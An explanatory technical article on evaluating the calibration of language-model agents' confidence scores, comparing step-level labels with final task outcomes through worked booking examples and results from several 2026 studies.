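# Scoring a language-model agent's confidence against its steps or against the final task outcome

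## What does it mean to score an agent's confidence?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a payment form, and using each result to choose its next action. Agents fix software, handle customer requests and operate websites. They fail often enough that the people who run them want a warning, which usually takes the form of a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that something is right. To score the confidence, an evaluator collects many cases, records whether the thing being judged was right in each one, and compares these records with the confidences. For a single answer to a single question, there is little doubt about what to record. But an agent's run contains many actions and ends in one result, so an evaluator can score the same confidence against either the actions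 or the result.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a booking agent as its running example. In a simpler version, a traveler asks the agent for the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver on May 14, with one checked bag. The agent looks up the traveler's account, searches that day's flights, fetches the fare rules for the cheapest nonstop one, and submits the booking with payment, but leaves out the bag. Each step is an action and the observation it produces, such as the list of flights, so this run has four steps. The trajectory is the record of every action and observation in order. The task outcome is a single score for the whole run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here it is 0 because the reservation lacks the bag.

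Benchmarks usually produce that mark automatically. In the tool-use datasets used in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026), a program checks the final state of the database, the agent's response or a list of required actions. An evaluator can also mark each step separately, and this mark is called a step label. Conventions differ on what makes a step correct. For now, a step counts as correct if a competent booking clerk would have done the same, so the four labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

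### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, prompts an agent to write a number from 0 to 100 after every action. Before it was trained to do this, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in one probe, so a stated number may carry no information.

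Confidence can also come from token probabilities. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The geometric mean of these probabilities over an action's tokens gives a confidence score for the action without another model call. Oh and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot consistently get these probabilities from most frontier models.

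Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no such access. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and measured, for instance, how much the sets of tools used in the different runs overlapped. The extra runs multiply the compute required, and *Proxy Confidence* (2026) adds that the method fails when a deployed agent behaves almost deterministically, because samples that barely vary will agree even when they are wrong.

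Finally, a separate critic model can rate the action. In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the critic scores each proposed action before it runs, using records of how similar actions turned out on earlier tasks.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the first three sources across five models and four datasets and found none that was reliable across all of them. Even with a reliable source, we would still need to specify which event the number is the probability of.

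### Two quantities an agent can report

Action confidence is the probability that the proposed action is correct. A task forecast is the probability, assigned at some step, that the whole task will succeed. The two can differ widely at the same step. A booking agent may be nearly certain that searching for flights is the right next action, but give the booking only a 50% chance of success because cheap nonstop seats sell out. It may also be unsure which of two search tools to use but nearly certain that the booking will succeed, because either tool would work.

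A single agent can report its confidence in both its current step and the final outcome. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several articles. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and its confidence that the final answer would be correct. Reporting the second number added one line of output per step, and the 300 runs yielded 954 pairs of confidence estimates.

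Most studies collect either action confidence or task forecasts, but not both. Zeng and colleagues collect action confidence to decide whether to run the next action. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collects task forecasts before, during and after a coding agent's work. Hathidara also collects a forecast, arguing that the correctness of a single action is ill defined because many routes lead to the same goal.

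Researchers do not always check action confidence against step labels and forecasts against outcomes, though that would be the natural pairing. Oh and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of individual actions over a trajectory and tested whether the average predicted task success. In many of their settings, it did little better than guessing. Researchers also commonly copy the task outcome onto every step, so that each step of a failed run counts as 0. Labels copied this way are inherited labels. A score is calculated the same way whichever kind of label is used, so the score alone does not show which kind it was.

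### Three scores and a gap

Suppose an evaluator has *n* confidences *c*, each with a label *y* that is 1 or 0.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An agent is calibrated if, among all the actions it rates at 0.8, eight in ten prove correct. The evaluator sorts the confidences into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |mean y in bin m − mean c in bin m|

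where nₘ is the number of confidences in bin m. Zero is perfect. The weakness is that a forecaster can reach zero without telling any two cases apart, simply by giving the average success rate every time. Something close to this happened in one of Hathidara's experiments. Training on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, brought the ECE down from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Over the same training the mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful runs. Hathidara accordingly credits much of the improvement to the agent's having learned the base rate. ECE also depends on the bins. Lin and colleagues warn that a different number of bins, or bins of equal size instead of equal width, can change which method comes out ahead, and that small samples push the score upward.

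**The Brier score** is the mean squared distance between confidence and label:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant answer of 0.5 always gets 0.25. If the true probability of success is *p*, the expected score for a stated confidence *c* is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, and Hathidara uses it as a training reward for this reason. The term p(1 − p) depends on the task rather than the forecaster, so a low score may only mean that nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. In the ALFWorld experiment, a constant guess of 0.057 would have scored about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

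**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Draw one case with label 1 and one with label 0, and write c⁺ and c⁻ for their confidences. Then

AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one of them leaves it unchanged. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Sethi (2026) stresses in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that AUROC is undefined, not perfect, when the sample contains only successes or only failures.

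Kaddour and colleagues observed this when they asked reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, to look for bugs in a proposed patch before estimating whether it worked. The estimates fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and by 0.12 on patches that did not. ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, while AUROC changed little, from 0.58 to 0.55. The reviewers became less overconfident but no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

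A high AUROC also does not guarantee that acting on the confidence score will help. In one of Sethi's experiments, a checker reached an AUROC of 0.990 but did not change how any run ended, and it multiplied the number of model calls by 4.32.

None of the three scores shows the direction of an error. The **signed gap** does. It is the mean confidence minus the success rate, so it is positive when the agent is overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues measured it on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After a patch was ready, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average, but 22 percent of its patches succeeded, a gap of +0.55. Because the signed gap is an average, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the same study, the gap was +0.31 a quarter of the way through the work and −0.10 three quarters of the way through.

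### The same four numbers, scored twice

Return to the booking, and suppose that the agent attached an action confidence to each step: 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Step | Confidence | Step label | Squared error | Inherited label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Search the flights | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Fetch the fare rules | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
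| Submit the booking | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Mean** | **0.8** | **0.75** | **0.105** | **0** | **0.655** |

The Brier score is 0.105 against the step labels, which is good. It is 0.655 against the inherited outcome, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. The agent's actions and confidences are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the target.

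The other scores differ in the same way. The signed gap is +0.05 against the step labels, which is almost no gap, and +0.80 against the outcome, which looks like gross overconfidence. AUROC is 1 against the step labels because the one wrong step received the lowest confidence, but it is undefined against the outcome because all four labels are 0. ECE with ten bins is 0.25 against the step labels and 0.80 against the outcome. The 0.25 is largely due to the tiny sample, and it would be 0.05 if all four confidences fell in one bin.

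Which verdict is fair depends on what the agent's numbers were meant to predict. As confidences in individual actions they were good, because the three correct actions got high values and the mistake got the lowest. If the agent had offered the same four numbers as forecasts of whether the whole booking would succeed, 0.655 would be the relevant score, although a single failed task is very weak evidence of bad forecasting. Tasks given a well-founded 0.8 still fail about one time in five, so it takes many tasks to show whether the 0.8 was justified.

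Scoring against the outcome can also make the agent's confidence look better than scoring against the steps does. Suppose the fare had happened to include a bag, so that the booking passed. The fourth action would still be a mistake by the clerk's standard, so the score against the step labels would still be 0.105, but the score against the outcome would drop to 0.055.

In training, the choice of target changes what the agent learns to report. Hathidara's Brier reward is 1 minus the squared error between the agent's confidence and the outcome of the run. The account lookup was a correct action with a confidence of 0.9, but because the run failed, it gets a reward of 0.19, compared with 0.99 if it were scored against its step label. The low reward makes sense for Hathidara's agent because its prompt asks for a forecast of the outcome. If the confidence were about the action, the same reward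 would train the agent to report lower confidence in correct actions.

### When an action cannot be taken back

A poor choice of target matters more when an agent acts before a person has read its output. Oh and colleagues note that agents now make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands. Zeng and colleagues add submitting forms and deleting files, and observe that task success is known only after the interaction ends, by which time any payment has gone through.

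Suppose the operator of the booking agent sends every action rated below 0.7 to a human. This rule would stop only the payment, as the operator wants. But if the operator had first scored the confidences against inherited outcomes, the Brier score would have been 0.655, and the operator might well have switched the rule off.

High confidence in each action doesn't mean the task will succeed. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book a flight and a room in one particular hotel, and the hotel fills up after the agent has paid for a nonrefundable flight. Each action may have been reasonable when the agent took it, so action confidence would not have predicted the failure, however well it scored against step labels. A forecast for the whole trip might have, if the agent had made one before it paid.

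The value of a warning also depends on what the next action would do. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. Two runs can have the same probability of failure and still call for different responses. An operator deciding whether to let the agent send the email needs to know whether the confidence score refers to the email or to the whole task, and whether anyone has tested it against outcomes of that kind.

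## What counts as a correct step, and how is confidence scored against it?

In the booking example, a step counted as correct if a competent clerk would have done the same. Benchmarks don't have a clerk to judge thousands of steps, so researchers instead use one of several rules that a program or another language model can apply. These rules can give different labels to the same action, so an evaluator who reports a calibration score for action confidence has to say which rule produced the labels.

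### Rules that judge the step itself

The simplest rule compares the agent's action with a reference action, usually one a person took while demonstrating the task. Zeng and colleagues use it for two of their benchmarks. On Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website tasks, a step is correct if the agent picks an acceptable page element and the right operation, such as a click. On AMEX, a collection of Android phone tasks, they score only taps, and a tap is correct if it lands inside the box that marks where a person touched the screen. An action that matches the reference is rarely a mistake. The rule mostly errs by marking good actions wrong, because a task often has several good solutions and the reference contains only one. For example, an agent that reaches the fare page through a menu gets a 0 if the reference used the search box.

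In environments that return a reward after each action, a step can count as correct if the reward goes up. For InterCode-Bash, a set of command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues label a command correct if it raises the reward by more than 0.05, or if it is the final command and leaves the reward at 0.7 or higher without lowering it. This rule needs no reference path, but it can mark useful preparation as incorrect, such as listing the files in a folder, because the reward may not change. In the first version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may contain some noise.

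A rule based on progress gives credit for preparation. Mind2Web-Live, which runs on the real web, lists key nodes for each task: the addresses, page elements or values that a run has to reach on the way. If only the step that reaches a node counts, 13.7 percent of steps are correct, and the clicks that led there get no credit. Zeng and colleagues instead count every step up to and including the last key node that the run reaches, which raises the share to 26 to 30 percent, depending on the model. Each run's labels are then a row of 1s followed by a row of 0s. A pointless detour before the last node reached counts as correct, and a sensible step after it counts as wrong if the run ends before the agent gets to the next one. These labels can't be assigned until the run is over, and any confidence score that declines steadily through a run would rank that run's steps perfectly.

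In environments where a program has access to the full state, such as the text game ALFWorld, it can compute how many actions the shortest route to the goal still requires. A lenient rule accepts any step that does not increase this distance, and a strict rule accepts only steps that reduce it. The lenient rule may never mark a step incorrect for an agent that opens and closes the same drawer until its time runs out. The strict rule marks a step incorrect when an agent looks for a mug in the wrong cupboard, even if the cupboard was a reasonable place to look, because the distance is calculated from the mug's actual location, which the agent does not know.

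Finally, an evaluator can use a language model to judge each step. Zeng and colleagues' judge accepts a step if it serves the same purpose as the reference action, explores harmlessly or makes some progress. It rejects a clearly wrong choice, a destructive action that the reference did not include, or a repetition that achieves nothing. A judge can recognise an alternative route that a matching rule would miss, but it also reads the agent's stated reasoning, and a plausible explanation may sway it.

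The rules label steps differently even on a short run. Suppose the booking agent searches for flights on the wrong date, then searches the right date with a different tool from the one in the reference, then pays without adding the bag. The fare is nonrefundable, the airline doesn't add bags after payment, and the benchmark gives partial credit for a reservation on the right flight.

| Step | Confidence | Matches reference | Reward rises | Distance does not rise | Distance falls | Success still possible |
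|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search the wrong date | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search the right date, other tool | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the fare rules | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay, without the bag | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.33** | **0.61** | **0.09** | **0.21** | **0.09** |

The Brier score ranges from 0.09 to 0.61, although the agent's actions and confidences never change. The reward rule does worst here because the only step it labels 1 is the payment, which ruined the task. A judge might label the search on the wrong date as harmless exploration or as a mistake.

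### A rule that settles the outcome

The last column of labels follows what Lin and colleagues call the survival convention. A step is correct exactly when a successful continuation still exists after it. Write Yₜ for the label of step t, T for the number of steps and Y for the task outcome. Once success has become impossible it stays impossible, so a 0 is never followed by a 1. After the final step nothing remains to be done, so the last label is the outcome itself. It follows that

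Y = Y₁ · Y₂ · … · Y_T

for every run. The other rules offer no such guarantee, since an agent can repair a wrong step and a series of reasonable steps can still fail.

After a wrong click, an evaluator can see that the click did not match the reference, but not whether the task can still be completed, which is what a survival label records. Researchers can restart the agent many times from the same point and use the share of successful runs to estimate the prefix value, the probability that the agent will succeed from that point. A single success proves that the survival label is 1, but no number of failures proves that it is 0, because a route may exist that the agent never finds. Lin and colleagues describe the choice of a labeling rule as a trade-off between labels that an evaluator can observe locally and labels whose product gives the task outcome.

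Survival labels also count wasted steps and recoverable mistakes as correct. An agent that wastes most of its steps receives 1s until too few remain to finish the task. If the airline in the example let customers add a bag after payment, the payment would be labeled correct, and the agent's decision to stop there would get the 0. An operator deciding whether to let the agent pay would probably still prefer a label that marks the payment as a mistake.

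### A critic that scores actions before they run

Zeng and colleagues chose local labels, and their study shows what scoring against steps involves from start to finish. They published it in July 2026 with three benchmarks, and a revised version added Mind2Web-Live. The question they put to a critic model is whether a proposed action will be productive, meaning that it will advance the task, and the critic has to answer before the action runs. In their notation the confidence at step t should satisfy

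ẑₜ ≈ P(yₜ = 1 | task, current state, earlier steps, proposed action, bank)

where yₜ is the step label and the bank is a store of past experience. The critic sees the results of earlier actions but not of the one it is scoring. This makes the problem harder than judging a finished answer. A shell command can be well formed and relevant and still fail because a file or a permission is missing.

The critic starts with an empty bank of records. After each run, a language model that can see the whole trajectory labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and the bank stores the majority label. Zeng and colleagues call these hindsight pseudo-labels and use separate, rule-based labels only to score the critic. Each record also holds the task, a summary of the state, the action, what followed, and the confidence the critic gave at the time.

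For each new action, a word-overlap search finds the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones. The critic reads them along with a note of whether its earlier score agreed with the vote, and is prompted to correct for past errors of the same kind. A warning appears if the action repeats one of the previous three. The bank does not change during a run, so later events in a trajectory cannot affect the confidence in earlier steps. The method does not retrain the critic or require true step labels.

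The agent was GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, and the same model always served as the critic and the hindsight labeller. The data comprised 1,009 recorded trajectories from Mind2Web, 1,000 sampled episodes from AMEX, 200 tasks from InterCode-Bash and 232 tasks from Mind2Web-Live. The rules marked 16 to 20 percent of steps correct on Mind2Web, 59 to 69 percent on AMEX and 41 percent on InterCode-Bash.

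### How closely the confidences matched the labels

Zeng and colleagues compared the critic with six other ways of getting a confidence without training. Perplexity and mean entropy are computed from the action's token probabilities, and PRO uses the probabilities of five sampled completions. In verbalization, the agent states a number as it proposes the action. P(True) is the probability the critic gives to the word "True" when asked whether the action is correct. In chain of thought, the critic reasons in writing and then gives a number. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 against the rule-based labels, with ECE first and AUROC second in each cell.

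| Method | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.710 / 0.322 | 0.424 / 0.357 | 0.211 / 0.616 | 0.577 / 0.577 |
| PRO | 0.205 / 0.589 | 0.301 / 0.481 | 0.694 / 0.400 | 0.438 / 0.452 |
| Verbalization | 0.500 / 0.502 | 0.528 / 0.480 | 0.216 / 0.762 | 0.338 / 0.590 |
| P(True) | 0.396 / 0.623 | 0.416 / 0.608 | 0.232 / 0.691 | 0.402 / 0.566 |
| Chain of thought | 0.459 / 0.596 | 0.412 / 0.608 | 0.199 / 0.765 | 0.339 / 0.524 |
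| Critic with bank | 0.176 / 0.704 | 0.171 / 0.764 | 0.183 / 0.776 | 0.254 / 0.635 |

The critic with the bank had the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model, apart from one tie on ECE. Its ECE was up to 53.8 percent lower than the best competitor's. Some of the competitors were weak. Mean entropy had an AUROC far below 0.5 on both web benchmarks, so it tended to give wrong actions higher confidence. On Mind2Web-Live, part of that may come from missing data, because the interface returned no token probabilities for 46 percent of GPT-5.4's calls and the researchers filled the gap with 0.5. Verbalization and PRO also generated their own actions, so they were not scored on exactly the same steps as the other methods.

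PRO's results show how a low ECE can mislead. On Mind2Web-Live, its ECE was 0.301, and 30.3 percent of the steps in GPT-5.4's runs were correct. A method that assigned near-zero confidence to every action would get almost the same ECE. Near-zero confidence would also explain why PRO's ECE rises to 0.694 on AMEX, where most actions are correct. On Mind2Web, where very few steps were correct, PRO came second.

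The critic has the best Brier score of the seven methods, but its stated probabilities still contain a good deal of error, and a constant guess often scores better. With GPT-5.4, 19.4 percent of Mind2Web steps match the reference, so a confidence of 0.194 for every action would get a Brier score of 0.194 × 0.806, or 0.156. The critic scored worse, at 0.206. The constant also beats the critic with GPT-4.1 (0.148 against 0.294) and Qwen3-Next (0.136 against 0.169). On AMEX with GPT-5.4 the two are level, at 0.215 and 0.216. The critic still has some use, because nobody could choose the constant without step labels, and the critic, unlike a constant, ranks a correct Mind2Web step above an incorrect one about 70 percent of the time.

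The bank mainly improved calibration. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, removing it raised the critic's ECE from 0.176 to 0.318 but lowered its AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.672. The critic could already tell better actions from worse ones to some extent, and it mainly learned from the records how confident to be. The unproductive records mattered most. ECE rose to 0.241 when the critic saw only productive examples, and to 0.218 when the records were chosen at random. The benefit also grew with use. In the first version of the study, Zeng and colleagues report that the bank lowered cumulative ECE by 0.073 after 30 tasks and by 0.104 after 50. Over the whole stream, the reduction was 0.142.

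### Hindsight votes in place of true labels

The method works only if the hindsight votes are good enough to learn from. To test this, Zeng and colleagues built a second bank with the rule-based labels in place of the votes, and compared the resulting ECE with GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | No bank | Bank with votes | Bank with rule-based labels | Share of the gain that votes recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
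| Mind2Web | 0.318 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 95% |
| AMEX | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.154 | 61% |

The votes recover almost all of the gain on Mind2Web, but less of it on AMEX. The labelling prompt may have helped on Mind2Web, since one of its criteria for a productive step is whether the agent chose the element that "a careful annotator would pick", which is close to the matching rule the researchers then used to score the critic.

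The comparison measures how useful the votes were to the critic, not how often they were right. Changing the labels also changes which records count as productive, and therefore which examples the critic sees, so Zeng and colleagues warn in the revised paper that label errors may not explain all of the remaining gap. All their experiments use one model as both critic and labeller, so the critic's blind spots may reappear in the votes meant to correct them.

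### The same confidences under a more permissive judge

Because reference matching penalises valid alternatives, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge and relabel every step. The judge saw each run's actions, the reference actions, the agent's reasoning and, on InterCode-Bash, the shell output, but never the reward or any confidence scores. The next table shows how the labels changed on the two benchmarks that use reference matching.

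| Benchmark and agent | Correct by rule | Correct by judge | Agreement | Changed from 0 to 1 | Changed from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, GPT-4.1 | 18.1% | 27.6% | 76.8% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 31.7% | 74.5% | 18.9% | 6.6% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-Next | 16.3% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| AMEX, GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 84.0% | 73.7% | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| AMEX, GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 18.9% | 0.2% |
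| AMEX, Qwen3-Next | 58.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% | 17.0% | 0.8% |

Most changes turn a 0 into a 1, as expected from a judge that accepts alternative routes. The changes from 1 to 0 are harder to explain. For GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, they make up 6.6 percent of all steps, but only 19.4 percent of steps matched the reference. The judge therefore rejected about a third of the matching actions, although its instructions told it to accept any action that serves the same purpose as the reference. Some of those rejections are probably judge errors. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that either set of labels is more accurate, and say that agreement between the two cannot settle which is.

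The critic kept the best AUROC in all twelve combinations and the best result on all three scores in ten. In the other two, both on Mind2Web-Live, it narrowly missed the best result on at least one other score. Its lead over the other methods therefore holds under a quite different definition of a correct step, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the method works.

The size of the critic's scores, though, depends heavily on the labels. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, switching to the judge's labels lowered the critic's ECE from 0.176 to 0.076 and raised its AUROC from 0.704 to 0.835, without any change in its confidences. Its Brier score improved to 0.159, while the best constant guess worsened to 0.217 because the judge's labels are more evenly split. The critic therefore clearly beats the constant under the judge's labels, after losing to it under the other set. On Mind2Web-Live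 with GPT-5.4, the judge's labels raised the critic's ECE from 0.171 to 0.199 and lowered its AUROC from 0.764 to 0.667, even though the judge accepted 59 to 70 percent of steps on that benchmark, more than twice the share under the progress rule.

### Sending the least confident steps to a reviewer

To test whether the critic could help stop bad actions, Zeng and colleagues discarded the half of steps with the lowest confidence and measured the share of the remaining steps that were correct. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, this share rose from 19.4 percent to 28.8 percent with the critic and to 23.4 percent with chain of thought. With mean entropy, it fell to 11.4 percent because the discarded half contained about 70 percent of all correct actions.

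They then simulated a reviewer with limited time, who perfectly corrects the one, two or three steps with the lowest confidence in each task. The task succeeds if every step is then correct. Without review, 2.1 percent of tasks succeed on Mind2Web, 20.6 percent on AMEX and 16.4 percent on Mind2Web-Live. The table compares the success rates after review, in percent, with those of a perfect selector that always sends wrong steps to the reviewer.

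| Benchmark | Steps reviewed per task | Perplexity | Chain of thought | Critic with bank | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Mind2Web | 2 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Mind2Web | 3 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 34.9 |
| AMEX | 1 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 43.9 |
| AMEX | 2 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 60.7 |
| AMEX | 3 | 49.0 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 1 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
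| Mind2Web-Live | 2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 3 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 22.4 |

Most of the increase in success from 2.1 to 23.7 percent comes from having a reviewer at all. Perplexity ranked Mind2Web steps worse than chance overall, with an AUROC of 0.340, yet three corrections guided by it still raised success to 20.7 percent. With three corrections, any task of three steps or fewer succeeds whichever method picks the steps. The critic itself adds about one percentage point over chain of thought and three over perplexity. On AMEX, the critic did slightly worse than chain of thought when the reviewer could correct only one step.

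With three corrections, the perfect selector rescues exactly those tasks with three or fewer wrong steps. On Mind2Web that is 34.9 percent of tasks, so about two thirds of the runs contain at least four steps that fail to match the reference, and no ranking of steps could rescue them with three reviews. On Mind2Web-Live, GPT-5.4 took about 12 steps per task and roughly 70 percent of them counted as wrong, which explains why review helped so little there.

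The simulation also assumes that a correction leaves the rest of the run unchanged, whereas in practice a different action would lead to a different page. On 200 Mind2Web tasks, Zeng and colleagues had the agent itself retry the flagged steps, with the page held fixed. Retrying the least confident quarter of steps raised the share of correct steps from 18.3 to 23.4 percent, compared with 23.6 percent when a perfect selector chose the steps and 19.7 percent when they were chosen at random. Here the critic's choice of steps made a clear difference, though the experiment measured correct steps, not finished tasks.

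### When the outcome is defined by the steps

These simulations count a task as successful only if every step is correct. This is Mind2Web's official criterion, and Zeng and colleagues also applied it to AMEX. On Mind2Web, the outcome therefore equals the product of the step labels by definition, which elsewhere is true only of survival labels. The trade-off that Lin and colleagues describe disappears because the benchmark's environment doesn't respond to the agent's actions. Each page in a Mind2Web trajectory comes from a recording of the task, so if the agent clicks the wrong link at step three, it still sees the recorded page at step four. A mistake doesn't harm the rest of the run or leave the agent anything to repair.

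In a live environment, an agent can click the wrong link, go back and still finish the task, or it can do everything correctly and fail because the last seat has gone. Mind2Web would count the first run as a failure because one step did not match, and the second could not happen there. Step and outcome scores can still differ widely on Mind2Web. With GPT-5.4, 19.4 percent of steps match but only 2.1 percent of tasks succeed, so if each step were labeled with its task's outcome, almost all labels would be 0. But the scores differ only because a task succeeds only when every step matches. Mind2Web therefore can't be used to test whether high confidence in an action was right when the task later failed for reasons outside the agent's control, or whether low confidence was right when the agent recovered.

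Mind2Web-Live responds to the agent, but the simulation there leaves the recorded runs unchanged and uses the same criterion, which no longer measures whether the task is finished. The progress rule counts every step up to the last key node a run reaches as correct. A run that stops on the second of four required pages is therefore labeled 1 at every step and passes, with half the task still to do.

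## What does confidence scored against the final outcome measure?

A run has one outcome but many confidences. An evaluator can either combine the confidences into a single number per run and score that against the outcome, or score each confidence against the outcome separately.

The booking agent's confidences were 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, and its run failed. Researchers usually pick the last confidence (0.6), the mean (0.8) or the minimum (0.6) as the single number. With an outcome of 0, the squared error is 0.36 for the last and the minimum, and 0.64 for the mean. Inherited labels gave a Brier score of 0.655, which is close to the result for the mean. For any run of T steps with outcome Y and mean confidence c̄,

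(1/T) Σₜ (cₜ − Y)² = (c̄ − Y)² + (1/T) Σₜ (cₜ − c̄)²

The score against inherited labels is therefore the score of the mean plus the variance of the confidences, here 0.64 + 0.015. The two options differ more when an evaluator pools steps from many runs, because a run of 50 steps then counts ten times as much as a run of five. An evaluator can also multiply the confidences, but the product equals the chance of success only under conditions that action confidences often don't meet.

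### Last, mean or minimum

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give a reason for each way of combining a run's step confidences into one score. The last confidence is the right one if reliability depends only on the final decision, the minimum if a run is only as reliable as its least confident step, and the mean if the quality of the whole run matters. They had agents state a confidence at every step of tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store, and compared all three scores with task success. The results are for an agent that acts without reviewing its own decisions.

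| Confidence for the run | ALFWorld AUROC | ALFWorld ECE | WebShop AUROC | WebShop ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Minimum | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

The last confidence ranks runs best by AUROC on both benchmarks, and the minimum ranks them worst. The minimum has the lowest ECE, by a clear margin on ALFWorld and a slight one on WebShop. It can never exceed the other two scores, so it reduces overconfidence even when it ranks the runs worse.

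The last stated confidence was also the best predictor of a correct final answer in a larger test. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 646 research questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt, and a language model checked the final answers. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC was 0.84 for the last stated confidence, 0.82 for the maximum, 0.71 for the mean and 0.69 for the minimum. The minimum probably does badly because an agent working on a hard question will report low confidence after some search, and one fruitless search does little harm if a later one finds the answer.

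When confidence is computed from token probabilities, the rule for combining scores across a run can determine whether high confidence goes with success or failure. Bouchard and Chauhan multiplied the token probabilities within each action, then combined the products across the run. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom customer-service tasks, the mean over the run had an AUROC of 0.725. The first action alone had an AUROC of 0.228, so low confidence in that action went with success. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of a length-adjusted score had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. The telecom figure is imprecise because the model succeeded on only about a dozen of those tasks. However, of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 21 had AUROC confidence intervals entirely below chance. An operator would need outcome labels from the same model and the same kind of task to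 know which rule to use.

### Fitting a function to the whole run

The rule can also be learned from labeled runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run. The features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression converts them into a probability of success. Because the last step is part of the run, the best function of the whole run can't do worse than the best function of the last step. But labeled runs are scarce, so the researchers kept the model simple and built one version that can drop most of the features.

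The next table gives the ECE and then the AUROC on three of the study's eight benchmarks: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and Humanity's Last Exam. "Rescaled" means the researchers also applied temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with one fitted parameter.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
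| Token probability, last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| Token probability, last step, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Token probability, all steps | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| Fitted function of the run | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

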